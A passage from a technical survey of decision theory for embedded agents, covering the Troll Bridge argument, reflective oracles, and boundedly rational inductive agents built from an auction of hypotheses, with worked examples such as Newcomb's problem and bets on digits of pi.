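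The argument does not depend on how bad the explosion is. If it left the agent with 4.99, step 4 would still hold, and the agent would give up a gain of 5 to avoid a loss of 0.01. The argument also does not depend on what the agent believed at the start. If a simple learner that does no logical reasoning began with a low opinion of crossing, it might never cross except in experiments, which would all end in explosions. If it began with a high opinion, it would cross on the first ordinary day, get 10 and keep crossing. According to Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, an agent that uses logical induction may cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop.

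### Does the argument hold?

Demski's 2017 text is a proof sketch that Demski had not checked in detail. Paul Christiano commented that he did not believe the argument, though he had not thought about it carefully. He urged caution about Löb's theorem and the phrase "sufficiently large", and suggested asking what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial wealth made trades aimed at getting the agent to cross.

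Demski replied that in some inductors the price of a claim jumps to $1 as soon as a proof appears. The proof would then wipe out the wealthy trader, and step 4 would hold. Demski expected the same outcome when prices move quickly towards $1 instead of jumping, but saw how this difference might block the proof and agreed that it needed more checking.

*Passing Troll Bridge* takes up Christiano's question and concludes that an inductor whose prices jump probably fails. The standard inductor also appears able to fail, because of the same loophole that keeps the agent from failing in the 5-and-10 problem. Once C has a proof, a small trader can bet on C without limit and overwhelm a wealthy trader who favours crossing.

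The post then closes the loophole by capping how many shares each trader can move at a time. In its version, staying is worth 0.5 and crossing safely is worth 1. A wealthy "enforcer" starts buying shares in a successful crossing when their price falls below 51 cents, and would spend all its money before letting the price fall below 50.5. As long as its money lasts, crossing looks better than staying. Traders who bet against it lose on average, since the bridge nearly always holds. A proof of C would no longer guarantee that the inductor believed C, so step 4 fails and the proof never appears.

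This result depends on the unproved assumption that the enforcer's opponents, who start with much less money and play a losing game, will almost certainly never catch up. The post bases this assumption on an analogy with known theorems about gamblers who go broke. It also assumes that news of successful crossings arrives at least as quickly as news of explosions. The modified market is not strictly a logical inductor, because some efficient traders could exploit it, but the post argues that every theorem in the original paper still holds for it.

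Commenters on *Troll Bridge* raise two more technical doubts. The first is that a version of the argument applies Löb's theorem inside a supposition, where it is not generally valid. The steps above avoid this because they drop both suppositions before applying the theorem. The second is that the theorem concerns proofs of any length, while a bounded agent finds only some of them in time. Demski answers that a bounded form of the theorem exists and that the argument holds under further assumptions. But the post leaves out the proof for logical inductors, so the failure is plausible but not established for the standard inductor.

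### Where the reasoning goes astray

Eisenstat (2015), in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, had already given the example behind Troll Bridge. One action pays 5. The other pays 10 if the agent's logic is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent can prove that taking the second action would pay 0, although we would expect it to pay 10. Eisenstat objects that the proof runs backwards, from the action to what must have caused it, which is valid logic but a poor way to predict what an action would lead to. Step 3 of the argument above has the same problem, because the agent's reason for crossing is inferred from the fact that it crosses. A causal decision theorist would cut that link, but Eisenstat knew of no good way to do so when the link is a logical one.

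One reply is that the agent is right not to cross, because an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that its own logic is consistent and should not stake its safety on that consistency. Demski accepts this for such agents but not for those that weigh risks. An agent that considers an inconsistency very unlikely should be able to cross as a gamble, yet by following the argument it becomes certain that crossing would end in disaster. Demski compares this agent to a chess player who sees a winning queen sacrifice but reasons that only bad players sacrifice their queens, and that a bad player would bungle the moves that follow.

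Giving up the chicken rule or exploration would leave the troll with nothing to punish, but it would bring back the misleading proofs of the 5-and-10 problem. Other ways of exploring do not clearly help. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) examined standard methods from the study of repeated gambles and found that a troll can be designed to defeat them. For example, if a method randomises, the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent randomises.

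In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski doubts that a looser link between proof and belief is a satisfactory solution, because tightening the link improves the agent's beliefs by every ordinary standard and so should not make its decisions much worse. Demski proposes keeping two separate estimates of an action's value. The first is the usual conditional expectation, which must agree with what has been proved. The agent learns the second from experience and uses it to choose. The two must match in situations that actually arise, but not in ones the agent only supposes. Under the suppositions of the Troll Bridge argument, the agent could then still value crossing at 10 despite the proof of C, so step 4 would fail. The agent would also explore only when it expected the information to be worth more than it would lose by exploring. Demski had not yet constructed such a theory, and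 expected that proving it could learn well would require assumptions, such as that no action is catastrophic.

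## Can an agent predict itself without contradiction?

The Troll Bridge agent goes wrong when it reasons about its own decision procedure. Even an agent with unlimited computing power can't avoid such reasoning by running its own program to see what it will do. If the program includes that step, each run starts another and none finishes. Two agents that simulate each other have the same problem.

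No other method can exactly predict every program either. Suppose a procedure could correctly report the output of any program. A program can contain a complete description of itself, so someone could write one that runs the procedure on its own description, then outputs 0 if the procedure reports 1 and 1 if it reports 0. Any report the procedure gives about this program is false, so the procedure cannot exist. The Simplified Adversarial Offer creates the same kind of contradiction for the omniscient agent.

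A more powerful predictor still faces this problem. A predictor with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any ordinary program eventually stops, could predict ordinary programs but not programs that use the oracle themselves. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a different device, which can answer questions about programs that consult it because it sometimes answers at random.

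### How a reflective oracle works

A query to a reflective oracle consists of a program, a history and a threshold p between 0 and 1. The program may use random bits and call the same oracle. The query is whether the program, run on that history, outputs 1 with probability greater than p.

- If the probability is above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is below p, the oracle answers no.
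- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random.

Some programs run forever without any output. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle then answers as if the remaining 0.2 were divided between the two outputs, making the probability of a 1 some fixed number between 0.3 and 0.5.

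Suppose the contrary program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 1 only if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

- If 1 − r were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Then r would be 1 and 1 − r would be 0, a contradiction.
- If 1 − r were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time. Then r would be 0 and 1 − r would be 1, also a contradiction.
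- The only remaining possibility is r = 1/2.

The oracle answers with a fair coin toss, and the program's output is also a fair coin toss. If the program asked about a threshold of 0.3 instead, it would output 1 with probability 0.3. The program cannot avoid this by working out its own probability more precisely. It can approximate that probability by trying one threshold after another, but the oracle's answers at the exact value may be random, so the program can never confirm that it has found the exact value.

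Fallenstein and colleagues build an agent that makes its choice with a single query. Suppose two actions have expected utilities U(1) and U(0), both between 0 and 1. An auxiliary program outputs 1 with probability

(U(1) − U(0) + 1) / 2

which is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2 and takes action 1 if the answer is yes.

This agent can handle the Simplified Adversarial Offer, as long as the offer runs the agent's program separately, with fresh random answers. Let c be the probability that the agent takes the contrary option. That option is worth 1 − c on average and the sure option is worth 1/2, so the auxiliary program outputs 1 with probability (1.5 − c) / 2. If c were below 1/2, the agent would always take the contrary option, and if c were above 1/2, it never would. So c must be 1/2. Both options are then worth 1/2,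 and the agent's beliefs about both are correct.

However, the agent starts with a program that specifies what each action would cause. The oracle can predict the program's output, but it cannot show whether the program is right about actions the agent doesn't take. The construction therefore does not solve the 5-and-10 problem or Troll Bridge, where the difficulty is working out what an untaken action would cause.

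### Why such an oracle exists

An oracle can be described by a table that lists, for every possible query, the probability that it answers yes. The table determines how every program that consults the oracle behaves, and this behaviour determines which answers are correct. A reflective oracle is a fixed point, meaning a table that gives correct answers about the behaviour it produces.

For the contrary program, only the entry r matters. The correct entry is 1 if r is below 1/2 and 0 if r is above 1/2, so a graph of the correct entry against r runs along the top and then drops to the bottom at r = 1/2. A fixed point is where this graph meets the diagonal, on which the correct entry equals the actual one. Any entry is correct at exactly 1/2, so the graph has a vertical segment there, which crosses the diagonal. If the oracle could not randomise, the graph would have a gap at 1/2 and would jump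 over the diagonal. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that a similar crossing exists for all queries at once.

There can be more than one fixed point. For example, a compliant program asks the oracle the same question but outputs 1 if the answer is yes. The oracle can, without contradiction, always answer yes, always answer no, or toss a fair coin. The definition does not favour any of these, so the same program can behave differently with different oracles.

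### Computing the oracle in the limit

The original proof does not explain how to find the table. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a search that does. It puts all queries in a list and proceeds in stages:

1. At stage k, it considers tables that cover only the first k queries, with probabilities in multiples of 1/2ᵏ.
2. It tests a table by running the programs in those queries for k steps each. The table fails if a program has already produced an output with enough probability to settle a query and the table gives the wrong answer.
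3. If a table passes, the search looks for a finer table that agrees closely with it and covers one more query.
4. If no such table passes, the search goes back and tries another table from an earlier stage.

Each stage has finitely many tables, so the search can return to it only finitely often. The answers therefore converge to those of a reflective oracle, which is what it means to compute the oracle in the limit. Stopping the program at any time gives a provisional answer, but no indication of how close it is to the final one.

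No program can compute a reflective oracle outright. If one could, another program could calculate, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers yes about it, and then do the opposite of the likelier answer. Since this second program never consults the oracle or tosses a coin, its output is certain, and the oracle's probability of answering yes must be exactly 0 or 1. An estimate within 1/3 is enough to tell which, so the oracle's answer would be wrong.

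Computability in the limit is still an improvement on AIXI. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI cannot be computed even in the limit, although a version that chooses nearly optimal actions can be. Leike and colleagues prove that agents with a reflective oracle can be exactly optimal and still computable in the limit.

### A class that contains its own best predictor

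Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable, so it is not one of its own hypotheses. In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) regard this as a fundamental flaw, because real environments contain other systems as powerful as the predictor. An ordinary, deterministic oracle does not help. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that such an oracle makes the original predictor computable but also enlarges the class of hypotheses, and the best predictor for the larger class cannot be computed even with the oracle.

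With a reflective oracle, the hypotheses are all the programs that may consult the oracle. A program can find any hypothesis's forecast to any precision by querying one threshold after another. It can then average the forecasts using their prior weights and output 1 with the resulting probability. This program is the mixture of all the hypotheses, and because it consults the oracle, it is also one of them.

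The class now includes the environment that defeated every computable predictor by producing whichever outcome the predictor gave a lower probability. If this environment has a prior weight of one in a million, as before, the predictor's total excess surprise averages less than 20 bits. Each day on which the forecast is not exactly 1/2 adds more than one bit, because the environment is then certain to produce the less likely outcome. Such days therefore number fewer than 20 on average, however long the run. On all the remaining days, the forecast is exactly 1/2, and the environment gets a random answer when it queries the oracle for the less likely outcome.

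This solves the grain-of-truth problem for prediction, since the class includes environments that contain equally powerful agents. Meulemans and colleagues use the same device to build a class of universes for their embedded agents. But solving the prediction problem doesn't guarantee good actions. Leike and colleagues describe a "dogmatic" prior under which any departure from a given policy probably leads to zero reward forever. An agent with this prior follows the policy and never tests the belief, unless the policy's expected future reward becomes very low.

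### An agent whose self-model includes itself

Catt and colleagues' proof that Self-AIXI approaches full planning requires the agent's own policy to be in its mixture of policies. This condition is hard to meet because the agent's policy depends on the mixture, which tends to make it harder to compute than any policy in the mixture.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* solves this problem by letting the policies consult a reflective oracle. The mixture of these policies is also in the class, so an agent with the oracle can estimate the value of each action to any precision. But if two actions have exactly the same value, no estimate is precise enough to confirm the tie, so the agent compares them with the same kind of query as before. For the delivery driver, buying the highway pass is worth 0.73 and not buying it is worth 0.60, so the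 auxiliary program outputs 1 with probability (0.73 − 0.60 + 1) / 2 = 0.565. This is above 1/2, so the oracle answers yes and the driver buys the pass. In a tie, the probability is exactly 1/2, and either answer is acceptable because the actions are equally good.

Self-AIXI's whole procedure is a program that consults the oracle, so its policy is in the class and its self-model gives that policy positive weight. As Self-AIXI acts, its predictions of its own actions become accurate. This holds both in environments that an ordinary program can simulate and in those that use the same oracle.

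Catt and colleagues' other condition is that the agent be sensible off-policy. Wyeth and colleagues do not address it, and they point out that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments. An agent with consistent beliefs about itself can therefore still be like the driver who never buys a pass.

### Learning a rule that covers only part of the data

An agent may know, or be able to learn, a rule about part of its environment even if no hypothesis in its class describes the whole environment. For example, the driver's radio might report each morning whether the highway is clear, and always be right. If each day is recorded as two bits, the first for the report and the second for the actual state of the highway, with 1 for clear and 0 for jammed, then every even bit repeats the bit before it. The odd bits may follow no computable pattern, so the rule does not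 determine how likely any complete record is.

Kusum recounts a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that Solomonoff's predictor can fail to learn even this rule. They use the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd bits so that its forecasts of the even bits repeatedly become uncertain. The predictor does learn such rules if its forecast probabilities are rescaled to always add up to 1.

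Kusum proves that the best predictor with a reflective oracle learns the even bits too. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that copies its forecasts for the odd bits and is certain that each even bit will repeat the one before. This hypothesis can consult the oracle about the predictor, so it belongs to the class and has some weight w. Since the two make the same forecasts for the odd bits, the probabilities they assign can differ only on the even bits. The predictor's total surprisal on the even bits is therefore at most log₂(1/w), whatever the odd bits are, so its probability for the correct even bit must approach 1. If w is one in a thousand, the limit is 9.97 bits, and the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of one half or less at most nine times. The same proof does not work for Solomonoff's original predictor, because a hypothesis that copies that predictor's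 forecasts is not in its class.

The general theorem covers any computable rule that sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability of the next bit. For example, a rule might limit the probability that the highway is clear after rain to between 0.6 and 0.8, and set no limits for other days. If the true probabilities satisfy the rule, the predictor's forecasts almost surely approach the permitted range. The bound on its errors grows with the length of the rule's description. If the description and the fixed overheads total 100 bits, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500. This bound holds over an infinite future, but it is a weak guarantee for a driver who makes one trip a day.

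Kusum also proves a form of calibration that holds for every possible sequence of bits. If the predictor keeps making forecasts between 0.75 and 0.85, the share of ones among the bits that receive those forecasts approaches that range, as long as forecasts near the edges of the range count for less. Logical inductors have a similar guarantee when feedback is prompt enough. Kusum's predictor always meets this condition because it sees each bit before it forecasts the next.

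### The price of the oracle

No bounded agent has a reflective oracle, and Leike and colleagues describe their solution as purely theoretical. They suggest that computable approximations could lead to practical methods, but no program can calculate a general bound on the error of these approximations. If a program could tell when the search's answer to any query was within 1/3 of the final answer, the contrary-program argument would again produce a contradiction.

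An agent could stop the search at a fixed stage and use the provisional answers. A contrary program with more time could run the same search, find the agent's provisional answer about it, and do the opposite. The approximation may still work well in environments without such a program, but the theorems do not establish when it does. Kusum's proof, for example, relies on the predictor giving weight to hypotheses that use its own exact forecasts, which a predictor with a fixed time limit may be unable to evaluate.

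Consistent oracle answers are easier to find for a small, closed set of queries. Fallenstein and colleagues consider a finite list of queries about programs, where each program calls the oracle at most B times and only on queries in the list. They turn n queries into a game with n × (2B + 1) players, each with two options. In any Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, the players' probabilities provide consistent answers. Ten queries with at most three calls each give a game with 70 players, which any method of finding Nash equilibria will solve.

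The choice of oracle also affects which hypotheses are in the class. An oracle can assign any probabilities to programs that never stop, so even an uncomputable hypothesis is in the class for some oracle. Wyeth and colleagues think it reasonable for one agent to use the same oracle to model itself and its environment, since their results still hold if the environment doesn't use the oracle. They find it hard to justify assuming that separate agents have the same oracle, except perhaps when the agents share a culture or are parts of one mind.

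### Reflective oracles and logical inductors

A logical inductor is computable and can hold beliefs about itself without contradiction. Suppose the contrary program outputs 1 on day n exactly when the inductor's price for the claim "the program outputs 1 on day n" is below 50 cents. The price then approaches 50 cents, as it approached 80 cents in the earlier example. Although the program is deterministic, no efficient trader can predict its output well enough to profit.

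| | Reflective oracle | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Can a program compute it? | Only in the limit | Yes, but impractically slowly |
| Belief that the contrary program outputs 1 | Exactly 1/2 from the start | Approaches 1/2 over time |
| Why the contrary program is unpredictable | The oracle's answer is random | The price is too close to the threshold |
| Belief about a remote digit of pi | Certain and correct | Near 1/2 until someone can compute it, if the digits are unpredictable |

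The last row shows that a reflective oracle removes only one of the two difficulties with logical omniscience. An agent with the oracle can be part of the world it predicts, but it is never uncertain about a calculation that finishes. For example, a program that calculates the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of pi eventually stops, so the oracle must answer correctly about its output. Fallenstein and colleagues suggest that such an idealised agent could help separate the effects of limited computing power from those of being part of the environment. A logical inductor represents both kinds of uncertainty, but an agent that relies on one has no guarantee that its beliefs about itself are accurate on any particular day.

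## What standard of rationality can a bounded learner meet?

No bounded agent can have a reflective oracle, and an agent that chooses by a logical inductor's prices can be wrong forever about actions it never takes. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid both problems by setting a weaker standard. Their agent needs only an estimate of the reward it is about to receive and a good reason to ignore any rule that predicts a higher reward, rather than a belief about every option. They call an agent that meets this standard a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA).

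### Estimates, promises and records

The agent faces a sequence of decision problems. In round t, it chooses an option, states an estimate eₜ of the reward, and then receives the reward rₜ. Estimates and rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later problems may depend on earlier choices. The model assigns no reward to the options the agent does not choose, so there is no fact about what reward they would have given.

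A hypothesis has the same form as an agent. In each round it outputs an option, called its recommendation, and a number between 0 and 1, called its promise. The promise forecasts the reward if the agent follows the recommendation. The hypothesis class can be any list of hypotheses for the agent to consider, such as all programs that fit into eight megabytes or all programs that run within some time limit.

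The standard has two requirements. One is that the agent does not overestimate on average. Its total overestimation after T rounds is

L(T) = Σ (eₜ − rₜ)

and the average, L(T) / T, must eventually stay below any positive margin, however small. The agent is free to underestimate. By itself this requirement does not restrict choices at all. An agent that always bets on a digit of pi, and alternates between estimates of 0 and 1, satisfies it if half the digits are ones.

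The other requirement is coverage. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round in which the promise is higher than the agent's own estimate. If it does this infinitely often, it must have evidence that the promises are too high. The evidence comes from a test set M, a set of rounds in which the agent took the option that the hypothesis recommended. With pₜ for the promise, the record of the hypothesis after T rounds is

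record(T) = Σ (rₜ − pₜ), summed over the rounds in M up to T

The agent covers a hypothesis if it rejects the hypothesis only finitely often, or if the record falls towards minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis. A BRIA does not overestimate on average and covers every hypothesis in the class.

Each requirement depends on the other for its effect. Suppose the delivery driver's back road always pays 0.6, and a hypothesis always recommends it and promises 0.6. This hypothesis has a record of zero on any test set, so a BRIA can reject it only finitely often. The BRIA's estimate must then eventually stay at or above 0.6. Because a BRIA may not overestimate, it must also earn at least 0.6 on average. It doesn't have to take the back road, as long as its other choices earn as much.

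A hypothesis specifies an option for every problem and every record of past rounds, so it is a policy with a promise attached. A BRIA can follow different hypotheses in different rounds rather than commit to one policy, and hypotheses can specialise. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld described a hypothesis that bids on one special kind of problem every 10,000 rounds and promises nothing the rest of the time. The standard is also myopic, meaning that only the current round's reward counts.

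### Why a policy needs a promise

A simpler theory would leave out the promises and have the agent follow a policy more often if it has brought high rewards, a principle psychologists call the law of effect. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this principle fails when the agent tests different policies on different problems.

Suppose the agent chooses between two numbers each round and receives the one it picks. The rounds alternate between poor ones, which offer 0.1 and 0.4, and rich ones, which offer 0.6 and 0.9. A "greedy" policy always takes the larger number. A "modest" policy takes the smallest number above one half, or the larger number if neither is above one half. If the agent tests the greedy policy only in poor rounds and the modest policy only in rich ones, the greedy policy averages 0.4 and the modest one 0.6. The agent comes to prefer the modest policy, even though the greedy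 policy would average 0.65 over all rounds and the modest one 0.5.

Testing at random would remove this bias only if the environment cannot predict the random numbers. Every deterministic schedule of tests is biased on some sequence of problems. With promises, the schedule doesn't need to be unbiased, because the agent compares each reward with a promise about the same round. The greedy policy can promise 0.4 in poor rounds and 0.9 in rich ones, and it keeps these promises whenever the agent tests it. A BRIA must therefore eventually estimate at least 0.9 in every rich round, and it can avoid overestimating only by taking the 0.9 almost every time.

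### An auction that meets the standard

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that BRIAs exist by constructing one. Each hypothesis has an account of imaginary money, which starts at zero. In round n:

1. Every hypothesis bids its promise or its whole wealth, whichever is smaller.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and uses the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
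4. Every hypothesis, whether or not it won, receives an allowance. For hypothesis number i on the list, the allowance is n⁻¹i⁻², or 1 / (n × i²).

For example, in the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the sure option pays 0.5, and the contrary option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it. Suppose hypothesis 1, the "bold" one, recommends the contrary option and promises 1, while hypothesis 2, the "safe" one, recommends the sure option and promises 0.5. The bold hypothesis wins the tie in the first round.

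| Round | Bold bid | Safe bid | Option taken | Reward | Bold wealth after | Safe wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Contrary | 0 | 1.000 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.250 | Contrary | 0 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.375 | Contrary | 0 | 0.333 | 0.458 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.458 | Sure | 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.563 |
| 5 | 0.583 | 0.500 | Contrary | 0 | 0.200 | 0.613 |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.500 | Sure | 0.5 | 0.367 | 0.654 |
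| 7 | 0.367 | 0.500 | Sure | 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.690 |
| 8 | 0.510 | 0.500 | Contrary | 0 | 0.125 | 0.721 |

From round 5 onwards, the safe hypothesis can always afford its full bid, because it pays 0.5 and gets 0.5 back whenever it wins. The bold hypothesis loses its entire bid each time it wins, then has to save its allowance until it has more than 0.5 again. Its next wins come in rounds 13, 22, 36 and 60, and each later win comes about 1.65 times as many rounds in as the previous one. It wins 14 times in the first thousand rounds and 28 times in the first million, so the agent earns almost exactly 0.5 a round.

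To see why the agent does not overestimate, consider where the money goes. Whenever the estimate is higher than the reward, the difference leaves the winner's account. No hypothesis bids more than it has, so no account falls below zero, and the total overestimation cannot exceed the total allowance. Even with infinitely many hypotheses, the total allowance after T rounds is at most

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T)

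The first bracket is about 1.64, and the second grows only as fast as the logarithm of T. After a million rounds the product is about 23.7, so the average overestimation is at most 0.000024 a round. Over the eight rounds in the table, the allowances add up to 3.40 and the estimates exceed the rewards by 2.55. The remaining 0.85 is in the two accounts.

Coverage follows from the same accounts. If the agent rejects a hypothesis, the hypothesis promised more than the winning bid, so it must have lacked the money to bid its full promise. Its wealth is therefore below 1. But its total allowance grows without limit, so it must have lost nearly all of that allowance in rounds it won. It never pays more than it promises, so its record in those rounds is at least as bad as its losses. If the agent rejects the hypothesis infinitely often, the record must fall without limit, as coverage requires.

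In the example, the bold hypothesis has a record of −28 after a million rounds. The safe hypothesis has a record of zero, and its promise exceeds the agent's estimate only in rounds 1 and 4.

### What the auction costs to run

Running an infinite list of hypotheses would take forever, so the agent adds them gradually, for instance by giving hypothesis i no money until after round i. A hypothesis that has received no money cannot affect the outcome, so the agent does not yet need to run it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if each hypothesis takes at most some constant times g(t) steps in round t, the whole auction can run in about g(t) × q(t) steps, where q must grow without limit but can do so extremely slowly.

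Oesterheld explained to Filan that the published logical-induction algorithm is much slower than the auction because it has to search for prices that balance all the traders' orders. The auction only has to find the largest number in a list.

A BRIA always needs somewhat more time than its hypotheses. If it could run within their time limit, the class would include a hypothesis that runs the agent's program, recommends an option the agent will not take, and promises 1. Whenever the agent had at least two options and an estimate below 1, it would reject this hypothesis and could not test it, because testing means taking the recommended option. If there were infinitely many such rounds, the agent would fail to cover the hypothesis and so would not be a BRIA. The extra factor q(t) removes the contradiction because no hypothesis in the class then has time to run the agent's program.

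### Guaranteed payoffs, the Adversarial Offer and Newcomb's problem

The argument about the back road holds more generally. Suppose that in each round an efficient program can identify an option and a number Lₜ such that the option always yields a reward of at least Lₜ. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a BRIA covers all efficient hypotheses, its long-run average reward is at least the average of these numbers. A hypothesis that recommends the option and promises Lₜ never overestimates the reward, so from some point on the agent's estimates must be at least as high. It follows that nobody can keep extracting money from a BRIA through bad bets if it can always refuse them at no cost.

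The result rules out the failure in the 5-and-10 problem, where a wealthy trader could keep the agent from taking the $10 with bets that the market always called off. In the auction, a bid on the $5 does not lower a bid on the $10. When a hypothesis recommends the $10 and correctly promises its full value, its allowance grows until it can afford to win, and the BRIA learns to take the $10.

In the Adversarial Offer, the sure option guarantees 0.5, so a BRIA must average at least 0.5. The contrary option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent can reach this average only if the share of rounds in which it takes the sure option approaches 100%. A BRIA avoids the omniscient agent's contradiction because it never has to assign a value to the contrary option in rounds when it takes the sure one.

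The same reasoning leads a BRIA to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose it faces the problem repeatedly with a perfect predictor, and let a reward of 1 stand for $1,001,000. Taking one box always pays 0.999, and taking both always pays 0.001. A hypothesis that recommends both boxes can promise 1, but it loses 0.999 on every test where it can bid that full amount. The guarantee for taking one box requires the agent's average reward to be at least 0.999, so the agent takes one box almost every time.

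Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, had already argued that an agent that learns in this way comes to follow evidential decision theory. A BRIA also reaches the evidential answer, but it doesn't need conditional probabilities and only has to check whether it receives the promised rewards.

This does not answer the objection that a friend who can see into the opaque box would always advise taking both. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that the right choice is controversial. They judge an agent by the rewards it receives, and someone who thinks taking one box wastes $1,000 every time will not accept that measure.

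The result also requires the predictor to foresee the agent's tests. A predictor that knows the history can foresee them by running the auction, which uses no random numbers. But in Garrabrant's variant of the 5-and-10 problem, the predictor cannot foresee exploration. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem cannot foresee tests, a hypothesis that recommends taking both boxes can correctly predict a reward of 1 while the agent usually takes one box. Once the agent usually takes both boxes, an unforeseen choice of one box yields nothing. Taking one box then has no guaranteed payoff, so the result does not apply.

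### Random payoffs and the bet on pi

Many options have a known average payoff but no guaranteed one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an option's payoffs are independent random draws, and an efficient program can identify the option and calculate the mean, then a BRIA almost surely earns at least that mean in the long run. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, and whose errors are random in this sense, taking one box has a mean payoff of 0.989 and taking both has a mean payoff of 0.011, so a BRIA still learns to take one box.

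The digits of pi are fixed rather than random, so the theory needs a definition of unpredictability that applies to fixed sequences. The payoffs of an option are unpredictable with mean μ if no rule within a given computing limit can select in advance an infinite set of rounds on which the long-run average payoff differs from μ. The earlier argument about prices for digits of pi rested on a similar assumption.

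Suppose that in round t the agent can bet on the digit of pi at position 2ᵗ or take a sure amount x, which alternates between 0.4 and 0.6. Three steps determine what a BRIA learns:

1. A hypothesis that recommends the sure amount and promises x always keeps its promise. The agent's estimate must therefore eventually be at least x in every round.
2. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, a thousand tests bring in about 500 and the promises add up to 490. The record keeps rising, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often. The same holds for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, which pushes the estimate up to one half.
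3. The estimate must therefore approach at least 0.5 when x is 0.4, and at least 0.6 when x is 0.6. The average is 0.55, and the agent has to earn it.

An agent that cannot predict the digits can average 0.55 only if it bets on the digit when x is 0.4 and takes the sure amount when x is 0.6, with increasingly rare exceptions. If x is always 0.6, as in the original bet, the agent learns to take the 0.6. The standard thus supports the intuition about the 10¹⁰⁰-th digit without assigning a probability to that digit.

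In the second step, the digits must be unpredictable to the agent as well as to its hypotheses. An agent that could foresee some digits might test the digit hypothesis only when the digit was going to be 0. The hypothesis's record would then fall, and the agent could keep rejecting it even though it is right on average. A BRIA needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, so it could in principle predict digits that they cannot. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar theorem for another definition of randomness, under which no efficient betting strategy can multiply its money without limit.

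### Early decisions and the speed of learning

The standard does not guide an agent's first decision. In round 1 of the auction, every bid is zero, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule determines what the agent does. For example, the theory offers no guidance to someone who meets Newcomb's predictor only once.

The theorems also give no general rate of learning. Oesterheld told Filan that the speed depends on how soon a good hypothesis receives money and how much money goes to bad ones. Under the allowance of 1 / (n × i²), the fifth hypothesis on the list needs about 150,000 rounds to save 0.5 from its allowance alone, and the tenth needs about 3 × 10²¹. The tenth can get there sooner if it wins some rounds cheaply, but its position on the list still acts much like a prior probability.

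The designer can choose a more generous schedule. With an allowance of 1 / (√n × i²), the tenth hypothesis accumulates 0.5 in about 660 rounds. However, the agent also tests bad hypotheses much more often, and the limit on average overestimation after a million rounds rises from 0.000024 to 0.0033. Both schedules satisfy the standard, so it can't be used to choose between them.

Bounded optimality, the standard in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, applies from the first round. But the best program is usually hard to find, and a designer looking for it may run into the same paradoxes of self-reference. Oesterheld and colleagues give a general method for building a BRIA, but they guarantee sensible behaviour only in the limit.

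### Tests that never stop

A BRIA keeps testing any hypothesis whose promised reward keeps exceeding the agent's estimate, however badly the hypothesis has done. A good hypothesis may have had bad luck, and the agent can only find out by following it again. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld compared this with a logical inductor, which can test an untested trader by letting it bet a tiny sum that barely changes market prices. A BRIA has to follow a hypothesis to test it, just as someone has to exercise more to learn whether advice to do so was good.

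The agent will therefore go on making disastrous choices if some hypothesis keeps recommending them, although the tests become rare, as in the table.

For the same reason, a BRIA's behaviour converges only in frequency. Suppose it has to name the highest price it would pay for a ticket worth $1 if a coin lands heads. The share of rounds in which it says 50 cents approaches 100%, but it also names every other price infinitely often. A logical inductor's price for a remote digit of pi, by contrast, itself converges to 50 cents. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their standard could make a BRIA's estimates become consistent with one another, as a logical inductor's prices do.

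### Planning across rounds

Suppose taking a blue box pays 0.9 now but makes every option pay only 0.1 for the next thousand rounds. A plain box pays 0.5 and has no later effects. A BRIA learns to take the blue box whenever it can, so it earns about 0.1 a round instead of the 0.5 it could have earned from the plain box. It would also learn not to buy the highway pass if the morning and the afternoon were separate rounds, because the pass costs 0.15 in the morning and only pays off later.

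One remedy is to treat a whole day as a single round, whose options are complete plans. The driver's best plan is to buy the pass and take the highway only if it is clear. Its mean reward is 0.73, so a BRIA would learn to earn at least that much. The remedy works only if the problem starts afresh each day.

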